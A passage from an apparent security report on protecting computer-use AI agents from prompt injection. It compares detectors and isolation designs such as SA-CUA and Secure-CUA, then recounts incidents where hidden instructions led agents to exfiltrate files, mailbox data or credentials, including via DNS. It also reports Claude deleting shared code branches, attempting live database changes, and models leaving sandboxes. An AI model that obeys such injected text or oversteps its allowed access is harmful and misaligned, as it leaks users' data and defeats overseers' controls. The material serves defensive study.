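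Chen and colleagues trained a small AI model for the same job, using pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. From screenshots alone, it scored 0.93 and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pages. The scores aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ and this model had trained on examples from the same collection. On text versions of the pages, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model, and it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

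A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. This is a good reason to run the check as a separate step that can stop the agent.

### Whether pixels are safer than the DOM

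Some agents receive only a screenshot, while others receive the DOM or the accessibility tree, a similar description of the page made for assistive software. Screenshots are plausibly safer, because they contain only what a person could see.

The crawl supports this for hidden text. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, about 87% were invisible on the displayed page, and they confirmed only 236 as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared from the page by the time they checked. An agent that saw only pixels would have missed nearly all of the injections, including those in comments, metadata and text that matched the background. It would also have missed the white-on-white instruction in the invoice, unless it could read the file another way, such as by extracting text from the PDF.

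An agent that reads screenshots is also exposed to attacks that can't reach an agent reading only text. Du and colleagues tested one called WebInject, which makes changes to a page's pixels that a person wouldn't notice but that steer the model towards an action the attacker chose. GPT-4o detected none of these attacks, and SnapGuard detected 53%. Screenshots also make existing text filters harder to use. When Du and colleagues extracted the text from the screenshots and ran it through five filters, four of them caught at most 7% of attacks. The extraction alone took 79 seconds per image.

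| Hostile content | Agent that reads only the DOM or accessibility tree | Agent that sees only pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Text in comments or metadata | Exposed, if the software passes that part of the page on | Not exposed |
| Text in exactly the background colour | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Labels written for assistive software | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Visible text or a fake pop-up | Exposed | Exposed |
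| Changes to pixels that a person can't notice | Not exposed | Exposed |

When an injection is visible on the page, the evidence doesn't show that screenshots are safer than text. Chen and colleagues made sure that each injection appeared in all four versions of its page: HTML, plain formatted text, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. They tested three small general-purpose models as detectors, and all three had lower F1 scores on screenshots than on their best text version: 0.79 against 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.65 against 0.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.38 against 0.78 for GPT-5.4 nano. Larger models might lose less, and recognising an injection is a different task from resisting it.

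Saban's repeat of 50 VPI-Bench attacks on current models supports the same conclusion. The agents began to comply with 1 of 30 fake pop-ups but with 5 of 20 instructions in the page's ordinary content. Login pages on the test sites stopped most of those five attacks from going further. The models have apparently learned to resist pop-ups better than instructions in ordinary text, such as a false note about bank details. Fable 5.1's weaker result on graphical desktops fits this pattern, but the desktop and coding scenarios involved different tasks, so screenshots may not explain the difference.

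The structure of a page can also help a model resist injections. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 injections in four text formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text, but 1.1% in HTML or a structured snapshot. HTML shows when a sentence sits in a comment or an invisible element, which is a clue that something is wrong, and plain text removes that clue. Some of the improvement with HTML came from failed runs, because the pages were too long for some models and a fifth of the HTML runs failed. The snapshots did equally well with few such failures.

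Khodayari and colleagues didn't include screenshots in that comparison, and none of these experiments tested one agent on the same attacks while changing only its input from DOM to pixels. For now, a company can count on pixels to remove hidden text, but not to make the agent more resistant to what remains. Many agents, like Saban's, receive both formats and are exposed to every attack in the table. Neither format reliably shows who wrote the words on the screen, so researchers have begun to build agents that hide outsiders' text from the model.

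## Experiments that separate trusted from untrusted parts of the screen

An accounting system's "Submit" button and a supplier's note about changed bank details can appear on the same screen. Isolating the session doesn't separate them, because both come from permitted sites and both leave the session in the same screenshot. Several research groups have therefore built agents with a second boundary within the screen, separating content the site's operator controls from content an outsider could have written.

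### A planner and a reader

These agents split the work between two models, a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner receives the user's request and chooses every click and keystroke, but it never reads untrusted content. The reader can look at the whole screen but has no tools, so it can only answer questions. If an invoice contains an instruction to pay someone else, the reader may well follow it, but it can only give a false answer. The design applies Biba's rule that a trusted program shouldn't read untrusted data.

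The planner can also use an answer without receiving it. For example, it might issue a command to type the invoice's total into the Amount field, and ordinary software would then insert the total that the reader found. If an attacker has hidden a sentence in that value, the sentence ends up in the form as text and never reaches the planner as an instruction.

This separation protects the agent's control flow, which is the choice and order of its actions. It protects the data flow, the values those actions use, much less. A deceived reader can return the attacker's account number, and the planner will have it typed into the correct field.

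The design was easier to apply to agents that use text-based tools than to agents that click on a screen. A function such as send_email has a known effect and labelled inputs, whereas a click might submit a payment, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is at those coordinates. A planner also needs some information about the screen to choose its next click, and any view of the screen may contain untrusted text. The systems below differ mainly in how much of the screen they let the planner see.

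### A plan written before the agent looks

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planner never sees the screen. The design is adapted from CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use text-based tools. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent looks at the screen. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the reader whenever the program needs a fact from the screen, such as the position of a button.

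Because the planner can't react to surprises, it has to plan for them in advance. The program has the reader describe the screen, checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and chooses a branch based on the result before it clicks or types. Programs for computer tasks averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for the text-based tasks on which researchers had tested CaMeL. About half of the steps in the computer-task programs were fallbacks that a given run never used.

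An attacker can't add an action to a program that already exists, but this protection causes many tasks to fail. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They measured this on the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. A company can't process an invoice five times and keep the best result, so the 28% figure is closer to what it would experience.

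Foerster and colleagues also found that their own system is open to an attack they call branch steering. The attacker makes the reader report something false, so the program takes a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Many programs begin by finding and closing such a notice, so the reader returns the advertisement's position, and the program opens the attacker's site by clicking there, using only actions that the planner wrote.

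The experiments included two extra checks. The first compared the reader's answer with the DOM. It stopped the attack when the DOM marked the banner as an advertisement, but not when the attacker used a type of banner that could replace that mark. The second used additional models to confirm the answer, but it struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also rejecting many harmless pages. A separate attack that made small changes to the banner's pixels got past both checks.

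Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure-CUA* that an attacker can redirect a click without changing the branch the program takes. They gave the same system the task of upvoting a particular forum post and planted content that confused the reader about positions. In four of five runs, the reader returned the position of the downvote button on a different post. The program clicked there, even though it ran exactly as the planner had written it.

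### Regions that the site's owner labels

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for hiding the untrusted parts of a web page from the planner. The site's owner tags each element that may contain outsiders' text, such as a review or a merchant's name. A script in the page replaces every tagged element, including any that appear later, with a placeholder that shows only a name and number. The planner can still see the menus, buttons and layout, so it can choose one step at a time like an ordinary agent.

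To get information from a hidden region, the planner sends the placeholder's name, a question and the required type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one item from a list the planner supplies. Software rejects any answer of another type, so an injected sentence can't get back to the planner. Limits of five questions per element and ten items per list make it hard to extract hidden text piece by piece.

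Nikolić and colleagues built ten test sites, including a bank, a shop and a webmail service, and wrote 100 tasks for them. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but the typical cost rose by 5% to 84%. The researchers also strengthened attacks from the WASP benchmark that no longer worked on recent models and planted them in GitLab, a site where programmers share code. None of these injections succeeded against the masked agent, compared with 17% against the same agent without protection.

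The guarantee depends on complete labels. When Nikolić and colleagues left a single element unlabelled, the issue description that held the injections, 6% of the attacks succeeded. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules, so a willing owner could realistically do it. A company could probably label its own accounting system, or ask the vendor to, but it can't make every supplier label their portal.

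Some tasks need free text, such as a contributor's name. The reader may return a sentence for these tasks if the user approves it first. However, people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

An attacker can cause harm even when the reader only answers yes or no. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The planner can't see the project names, so it asks the reader whether each project is called "dotfiles" and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker's project name makes the reader wrongly answer "yes", Marko gets access to the wrong project. An invoice agent that searched a list of suppliers this way could choose the wrong one.

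When an owner provides no labels, a model can try to infer them. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the DOM with all the text removed, so that the page's wording couldn't influence its answer, and asked which regions outsiders were likely to have written. Compared with labels made by hand, it missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about a tenth on GitLab. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) also infers trust from structure, using clues such as a "Reviews" heading above a comment, and limits what the agent may click. Across more than 1,500 sites, it left about 0.1% of more than 90,000 paths through page structures uncovered. The two results measure different things, but both methods need the page's structure, which a screenshot doesn't contain.

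### SA-CUA: masking everything by default

Untrusted content masking leaves unlabelled regions visible, so an attacker could exploit any region that was missed. Seip and colleagues reversed this default in their system, SA-CUA, which blacks out the whole screen and reveals only what a rule marks as trusted. A missing rule may stop the agent from finding a button, but it doesn't expose the planner to an injection. SA-CUA also works on desktop programs because it uses the accessibility tree, which describes the contents of most windows, rather than the DOM, which exists only in a browser.

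The system assumes that the user lists the websites and email contacts to trust, and that nobody has broken into them. It also assumes that attackers can write only where those sites accept outside content, such as posts, messages and reviews. Finally, the user's request must be harmless and describe each value the task needs. Before the agent starts, a model checks that the request describes these values. It sends back a request such as "follow the instructions on the screen", which would let whoever wrote the instructions decide everything.

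First, normally before the agent runs, a model makes the rules. It receives the accessibility tree of a page with every piece of text replaced by its length, so it can see that a region is a navigation bar or a list of comments but can't read what the text says. It proposes rules such as "everything in the top navigation bar is trusted". Software reports how many elements each rule covers, and the model revises the rules that cover too many or none. A model then reads the real text and checks that the site's operator wrote everything the rules would reveal. An injection could influence this check, but the attacker would gain nothing because the check can only delete rules. In one run, the check removed the last six leaks.

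Each set of rules applies to one type of page. SA-CUA can reuse the rules made for one forum thread on a thread the agent has never visited, if both use the same forum software. In tests, this exposed no untrusted free text. Applying the rules for one type of page to another type on the same site exposed 4.8% of the untrusted free text, so SA-CUA makes a new set when no existing set fits.

The second step, masking, happens before every action. The software matches the current accessibility tree against the rules, reveals the trusted elements in the screenshot, and gives the planner the result. It can also reveal short values in fixed formats, such as prices and dates, because they can't contain an instruction. If it fails to build a mask after several tries, it ends the task rather than send the planner an unmasked screenshot.

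In the third step, the software checks each action and refuses any click that would land in a masked region, or any typing while the cursor is in one. The planner can't get around this by guessing coordinates, because the software checks the position itself. This check would have blocked a click on the fake cookie notice, provided the advertisement was masked.

### Endorsing a value

An agent that never acted on untrusted information would be of little use, since the invoice itself comes from outside. SA-CUA's fourth step, endorsement, lets the agent treat an untrusted value as trusted if it matches something from an independent source.

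In Seip and colleagues' example, the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and a forum post recommends termcolor. The reader extracts the name, and software checks that it has the form of a package name. The planner receives only a reference to the name, because the post's author could have written anything there.

SA-CUA decides which package names to accept before it checks the name in the post. Either a model that hasn't seen the post or the name answers from its own knowledge which package prints coloured text, or the planner lists a few names it would accept. Ordinary software then compares the name from the post with these. If "termcolor" matches, the planner may see the name and install the package, but an attacker's package would fail the comparison. Asking another model whether the package is the right one wouldn't be safe, because an attacker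 could register a package whose name is itself an argument, such as "this-is-the-right-package", and persuade that model too.

An attacker can therefore cause a refusal but can't get a value of their choice accepted. Checking that the package exists wouldn't provide this protection, because anyone can add a package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. That check is enough for a program from Ubuntu's official archive, because only trusted maintainers can add programs there.

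Other values need other sources, such as the user's contact book for a colleague's address. The software breaks a command into parts and checks each one. In one test, an injected comment told the agent to stop the printing service before downloading a project. The planner had declared only that it needed to download and save files, so the software would refuse the command to stop the printing service but could still approve the download.

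The weak point is the choice of source. Seip and colleagues use GitHub to confirm project names, even though anyone can publish there, because many of their tasks would otherwise be impossible. They acknowledge that an attacker could in principle manipulate this source.

### What SA-CUA stopped and what it cost

To test the masks, Seip and colleagues hand-labelled 20,744 screen elements from 18 websites and 13 desktop programs. When Qwen3.8-27B proposed the rules, SA-CUA exposed none of the 6,467 untrusted elements that could hold free text. Untrusted content masking, using labels inferred by the same model, exposed 44.1% of such elements on the webpages.

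That comparison covers only sites whose owners have provided no labels, so it doesn't show how well labels from a careful owner would work. The 44.1% is also far above the miss rates that Nikolić and colleagues measured. They used a different model, tested three sites, and counted groups of similar elements, whereas Seip and colleagues counted each element. SA-CUA achieved its result while also hiding 77% of the trusted content, compared with 5% for the inferred labels.

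Seip and colleagues then attacked three agents that used Qwen3.8-27B as the planner: SA-CUA, CaMeL for computer use, and an unprotected agent. They adapted 42 tasks from WASP and 65 from RedTeamCUA. They also wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the agent needs, such as swapping an email address for a lookalike. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL for computer use in three runs of each task, while attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in close to half of the tasks in the two harder sets.

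| Tasks | Unprotected agent completed | CaMeL for computer use completed | SA-CUA completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, adapted, under attack | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| RedTeamCUA, adapted, under attack | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Replaced values, under attack | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, small subset, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks from Nikolić and colleagues, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

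SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the RedTeamCUA tasks, and CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5%. Part of the gap comes from how specific the user's request was. When the request named the exact value, SA-CUA completed 98.7% of the tasks and CaMeL 37.3%. When the request only described the value, CaMeL completed 9%, because it had to plan without access to the value. The planning model also affected the results. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, SA-CUA completed 81.5% of the whole set and CaMeL 27.7%.

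Seip and colleagues placed every injection before the agent started, so they didn't test an attacker who watches SA-CUA refuse an attempt and then tries again. Retrying in this way greatly raised success rates against ordinary agents. SA-CUA's masks should withstand it better than a model's judgement, because rewording an injection doesn't make it visible to the planner. An attacker with many attempts would more likely look for an error in the rules or a source that accepts false information.

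Masking appears to provide most of the protection. When Seip and colleagues removed endorsement and the check on clicks but kept the masks, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 65 RedTeamCUA tasks and 3 of the 78 tasks with replaced values. Endorsement matters most against replaced values, because nothing in those attacks looks like an instruction.

The last two rows of the table show that, without any attack, SA-CUA completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. In one task, the agent had to send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the account number from past transactions. The payment failed because the number appeared only in a region that SA-CUA treats as untrusted, and nothing else could confirm it. In the mail program Thunderbird, where some tasks involved picking out genuine suppliers' invoices, SA-CUA completed 8% of the tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna.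 In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or about 4 times as many after allowing for the discount on repeated text.

A company could instead rely on a model that resists injections by itself. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest tasks through Anthropic's standard computer-use service. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a confidential sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address. Ten tasks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, but the results suggest that SA-CUA's drawbacks are easiest to justify where a single mistake is expensive, as with payments.

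### Copying text without trusting it

Choudhary and colleagues kept more of the agent's usefulness by asking for less. Their system, Secure-CUA, masks untrusted regions and has the planner write a short program for each action, where CaMeL's planner writes one for the whole task. If T is the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part, the action a must satisfy

a = f(T, g(U))

Here g determines what the program extracts from the untrusted part, U, and f determines how it uses the result. The planner fixes both before anything reads U. For example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The function g returns the text of the review, and f allows it to be used only as the text typed into that field. If the review contains "paste this into the Title field instead", the agent types those words into Description. The second requirement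 is that the model that finds the field receives only the masked screen, so hostile content can't move the click as it did in the upvoting attack.

On 400 ordinary web tasks, each run five times with three frontier models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL for computer use. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labels by hand. They measured only performance without attacks because, in their view, the protection follows from the design.

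Secure-CUA controls where an untrusted value goes but doesn't check whether it is correct. An invoice agent built this way could copy a fraudulent account number from the invoice into the account-number field, as the program allowed. SA-CUA should refuse unless an independent source, such as the company's supplier register, confirmed the number.

| System | What the planner sees | Where the labels come from | What an attacker might still do |
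|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | Only the user's request | It needs none | Steer the program to another branch, or move a click |
| Untrusted content masking | The page, with labelled regions hidden | The site's owner, or a model | Falsify a short answer, or use an unlabelled region |
| SA-CUA | Only what a rule reveals | Rules on the accessibility tree | Block a task, or corrupt a source that confirms values |
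| Secure-CUA | The page, with labelled regions hidden | Rules written by hand | Supply a false value for a permitted field |

None of the four guarantees that information stays private. Seip and colleagues say that SA-CUA could still disclose something confidential in a public post, for example. The two-model design could reduce what an outside provider receives. Foerster and colleagues suggest using a commercial model as the planner, which is never shown the screen, and running the reader on the company's own computers. The supplier's bank details would then stay in-house. With SA-CUA, a commercial planner would still receive the revealed parts of the screen, which might include the company's own records.

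### Where the labelling has to happen

A browser tracks which text belongs to a page's menu and which belongs to a comment, but the image it draws contains only pixels. An attacker who can upload a picture can draw a convincing "Submit" button in it, and nothing in the pixels distinguishes it from the real one.

A model could guess from the picture which parts to trust, but it would have to look at the attacker's text and images, which could deceive it. The methods that infer labels avoid this by first removing the text and then judging the remaining structure, which a picture alone doesn't have.

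A stream of pixels therefore protects the employee's laptop partly by discarding the information that these defences need. If only pixels leave the session, the labels have to be applied inside it. Untrusted content masking does this with a script in the page, and Secure-CUA with a browser extension. In SA-CUA, a server inside the virtual machine captures the accessibility tree along with each screenshot, so that the agent's software can build the mask before the planner receives anything. That software could run outside the session, as long as the session sends the tree with each screenshot and the company trusts the program that combines them.

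This affects which hosted session a company should choose for an agent. A service that offers only a video stream cannot support such a defence. With AWS's browser, a company could in principle build the masks from data sent over the DevTools connection. It would then have to ensure that the planner never receives the raw DOM or unmasked desktop captures. The employee's live view can stay unmasked, since the person approving a payment needs to read the invoice.

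The structure isn't always accurate. Seip and colleagues found that Booking.com and Amazon hide the visible price from the accessibility tree and put a copy for screen readers elsewhere on the page. Some programs draw their own text and may provide no description of it. SA-CUA keeps such areas black, which is safe but may leave the agent unable to work. A company that builds its own application can avoid many of these problems by labelling each field when it designs the screen. The accounting system could mark the payment reference as a supplier's text and the button beside it as its own.

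Labels made inside the session are only as reliable as the software there. All of these systems assume that the browser and operating system work properly. If a malicious PDF took over the browser through a flaw, the attacker could report hostile text as part of the menu, and the mask would reveal it to the planner.

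## Failures reported from systems in use

An agent that masks parts of the screen depends on the session's own software working properly. In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three of its products, including several cases in which data got out or could have. Some of the danger comes from attackers and some from Claude itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's internal log of agents that went further than the user wanted. In one case Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and in another it tried to change the structure of a live database. Models have also left sandboxes to complete tasks.

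### Three ways of containing Claude

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. This is a hosted session, although it runs code instead of a browser and the user sees a chat page instead of the container's screen. The container can't access the user's disk, so Claude can do little damage there but also can't work on files the user hasn't supplied. Anthropic therefore spent most of its effort protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

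Claude Code, a programming agent, normally runs on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, Claude can change files in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It resembles a hosted session only in limiting what the agent can do, whatever its instructions, because the agent still shares a machine with the developer's files and passwords.

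Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous. The original version ran in a virtual machine on the user's desktop computer, with access only to folders the user had chosen. An administrator could limit which folders were available, and a folder could be read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Login details stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside too, because the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

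The desktop version of Cowork also shares only the principle, but Anthropic began moving the product to its own servers on 7 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says sessions now run in the cloud by default, each in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. The sandbox can't reach a company's internal network, and the logins for connected services never enter it.

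A cloud session can still reach the employee's laptop through Anthropic's desktop app. If a task needs a local file, the app fetches it, and Anthropic's servers process the contents. While the app is open, the session can also use the employee's browser and control the computer, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A company that chose the cloud version to protect its laptops would have to restrict the app too.

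### The leak through an approved address

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found the first version of this leak in the hosted claude.ai container in October 2025. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that the container's default settings allowed connections only to a short list of addresses, mostly for downloading software packages. The list included api.anthropic.com, which programs use to send requests to Claude and can also use to store files in an Anthropic account.

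Rehberger wrote a document containing instructions for Claude and an API key, a string of characters that identified Rehberger's own account. When the user asked Claude to summarize the document, it saved the user's latest conversation as a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Claude had refused many earlier versions of the instructions. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, which would take about 19 hours to send with Mandiant's QR codes.

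Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying that it concerned the model's safety and was outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it said that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

The same leak worked in Cowork in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released the product. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file that appeared to explain how to analyse them but also contained instructions in tiny white type. Claude followed those instructions and uploaded a loan estimate, with financial details and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but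 the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test.

Anthropic says that the sandbox worked perfectly. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist. Cowork needs that address to contact Claude, so it couldn't simply be removed. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as listing safe destinations.

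An allowlist entry names a server, and the proxy checks only that name. The entry therefore permits every function the server offers, such as reading, uploading, sending messages, and creating public links. It also permits them for every account on the server, including attackers' accounts. Suppose the company in the invoice case uses an online accounting system that has the same address for all customers. An injected instruction could get the agent to sign in to the attacker's account there and upload the company's supplier list. The proxy would allow the upload even if the allowlist contained only the two sites the task requires.

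Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request uses. A second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, intercepts requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. A company could do something similar with a proxy that decrypts traffic, if requests to the accounting system identify the customer account they use.

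### Where the boundary itself failed

A control inside the virtual machine is only as strong as the virtual machine's own defences. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin, a security company, gained full control inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and used another flaw to remove its network restrictions. Anthropic had rejected the report in March because the attack requires someone who can already run code on the user's computer. That objection is reasonable, since such an attacker probably doesn't need Cowork to steal files, but the finding still supports controlling network traffic from outside the virtual machine, as the cloud version does. Anthropic says all traffic from a cloud session passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

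Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors had been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself had failed. A likely reason is that many skilled attackers have tested the standard components for years. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) describes a similar flaw, since patched, that could have let traffic past Claude Code's own allowlist proxy.

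Other failures happened before the boundary was in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three ways to run code in Claude Code before the developer had agreed to anything. The simplest used a project downloaded from a stranger, with a command in its settings file. Claude Code read the file on startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before processing such files.

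Standard components have not always prevented escapes. In July 2026, two months after Anthropic published its account, the security company Accomplish AI showed that Claude could escape Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac and read files across the computer, including login credentials. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the escape combined a flaw in Linux with the way the virtual machine shared the Mac's files. The hypervisor may therefore have worked as designed even though the user's files were exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people were running Cowork this way.

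Anthropic closed that report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although running Cowork in the cloud avoids the problem. This case supports moving an agent off the laptop, because the cloud sandbox doesn't share the laptop's disk. An agent that escaped from the sandbox would reach the provider's servers instead of the employee's files, which would shift more of the risk to the provider and its other customers.

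A link back to the laptop can undo some of that benefit. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run commands on that computer, even from a different machine signed in to the same account. An extension in an employee's home browser could therefore run commands on a work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features, including Cowork sessions, rely on the same design.

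### An instruction from a trusted employee

In the phishing exercise described earlier, Claude Code sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs after an employee pasted in an emailed prompt. The email looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

A hosted session would have prevented this theft, because a fresh cloud machine doesn't contain the employee's credentials file. It wouldn't protect anything the session itself holds, such as the invoice agent's login to the accounting system.

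After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. An accounts department could make the same mistake by forwarding a suspicious invoice to a shared mailbox that another agent reads.

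### What security software can't see

When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers couldn't see what Claude was doing. EDR software records which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact, and it warns the security team about suspicious behaviour. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked this monitoring, so the EDR software could record Cowork's activity only as a single process, without showing what happened inside it.

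Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as watching events live. Moving Cowork to the cloud doesn't solve this problem, because the agent no longer runs on a computer that the customer monitors, so the customer relies on the provider's records. Even complete records can be hard to interpret. If a hidden instruction has led an agent to send data to a permitted destination, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

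Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which an agent reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox. In Radware's test, the attacker sends the victim an email with instructions hidden in its formatting, and the victim later asks for a report on the day's emails. Following the hidden instructions, the agent finds an employee's name and address in another email and opens a URL that contains them. The URL points to the attacker's server, so opening it delivers the data.

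The agent refused Radware's early attempts, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so web filters and EDR software at the user's company could not detect it, and the user saw nothing unusual. OpenAI already limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, a known route for leaks, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the research agent could open. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

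Radware recommends, and sells, software that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. Limiting which sites the agent could reach would have been a simpler defense, but that is hard to do for an agent that researches the open web. It is easier for an invoice agent, which needs only a couple of sites. A company that runs the agent's browser in its own section of a cloud network can also log the connections itself.

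Data can also leak from the user's own device. Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could send the user a message containing an external image. When the user opened the message, their device requested the image from the attacker's server, and the request could carry a link that let the attacker download the user's files. An allowlist on the agent's session wouldn't affect that request. If the user also read such messages in an isolated browser, the request would come from the remote machine, where the company could block it.

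### The gap in Amazon's sandbox

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, from the same family as the AgentCore browser, runs code written by an agent, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Each session has its own microVM. Customers could choose a network setting called Sandbox, which AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external access". Two security teams independently found that the isolation was incomplete. BeyondTrust (2026) told AWS about the gap in September 2025, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it that November.

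The gap was in DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The Sandbox setting blocked ordinary connections to outside servers but still let code look up any public name. A lookup for a name under a domain eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so code in the sandbox can put data into the name it looks up, and the owner can put instructions into the reply. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. BeyondTrust used it to operate a sandbox remotely and copy out sample customer records and keys.

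An attacker would first need to get code running in the sandbox. BeyondTrust did this with a spreadsheet whose contents led the agent to write the code. The permissions that the customer had given the sandbox then determined what the attacker could steal. BeyondTrust found that the default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit let the sandbox read every file store in the customer's account and every secret the customer kept in AWS's password store. Unit 42 reports that AWS has since added a warning that these defaults are for development and testing. Customers who believed that no data could leave the sandbox may well have given it broad permissions.

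AWS introduced a fix in November 2025 but withdrew it the same month. In December it decided to change the setting's description instead. BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in April. AWS had argued that the service was working as expected, because the sandbox needs DNS to find Amazon's storage service. For complete isolation, it recommends that customers run the interpreter in their own virtual private cloud, where they can also filter DNS lookups.

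Unit 42 also examined the local service from which code in a microVM can fetch the agent's AWS credentials. The service answered simple requests without requiring a session token. This could have exposed the credentials in a web application with a flaw that lets outsiders make the server fetch an address they choose. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the token for newly deployed agents. Browser and code sessions in accounts that already used the service apparently still accept requests without a token by default, so older customers may want to check their settings.

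In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed another flaw. The software that customers use to control the interpreter did not properly filter package names before installing the packages in the sandbox. None of these attacks required an escape from the microVM, and BeyondTrust praised that part of AWS's design.

| System | What got past the boundary | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Mailbox data, in a web address | Fixed within two months of the report |
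| claude.ai code container | Files, to another Anthropic account | Closed the report, then accepted it as in scope |
| Cowork, local version | Files, to another Anthropic account | Now accepts only the session's own token |
| Cowork on Windows | Traffic, after an attacker removed the restrictions | Said that it didn't qualify as a security issue |
| Cowork on a Mac | Files outside the chosen folders | Closed the report without a direct fix |
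| AgentCore, Sandbox setting | Data, in DNS lookups | Declined to fix it, then did so after publication |
| AgentCore credential service | Credentials, without a session token | Requires a token for newly deployed agents |

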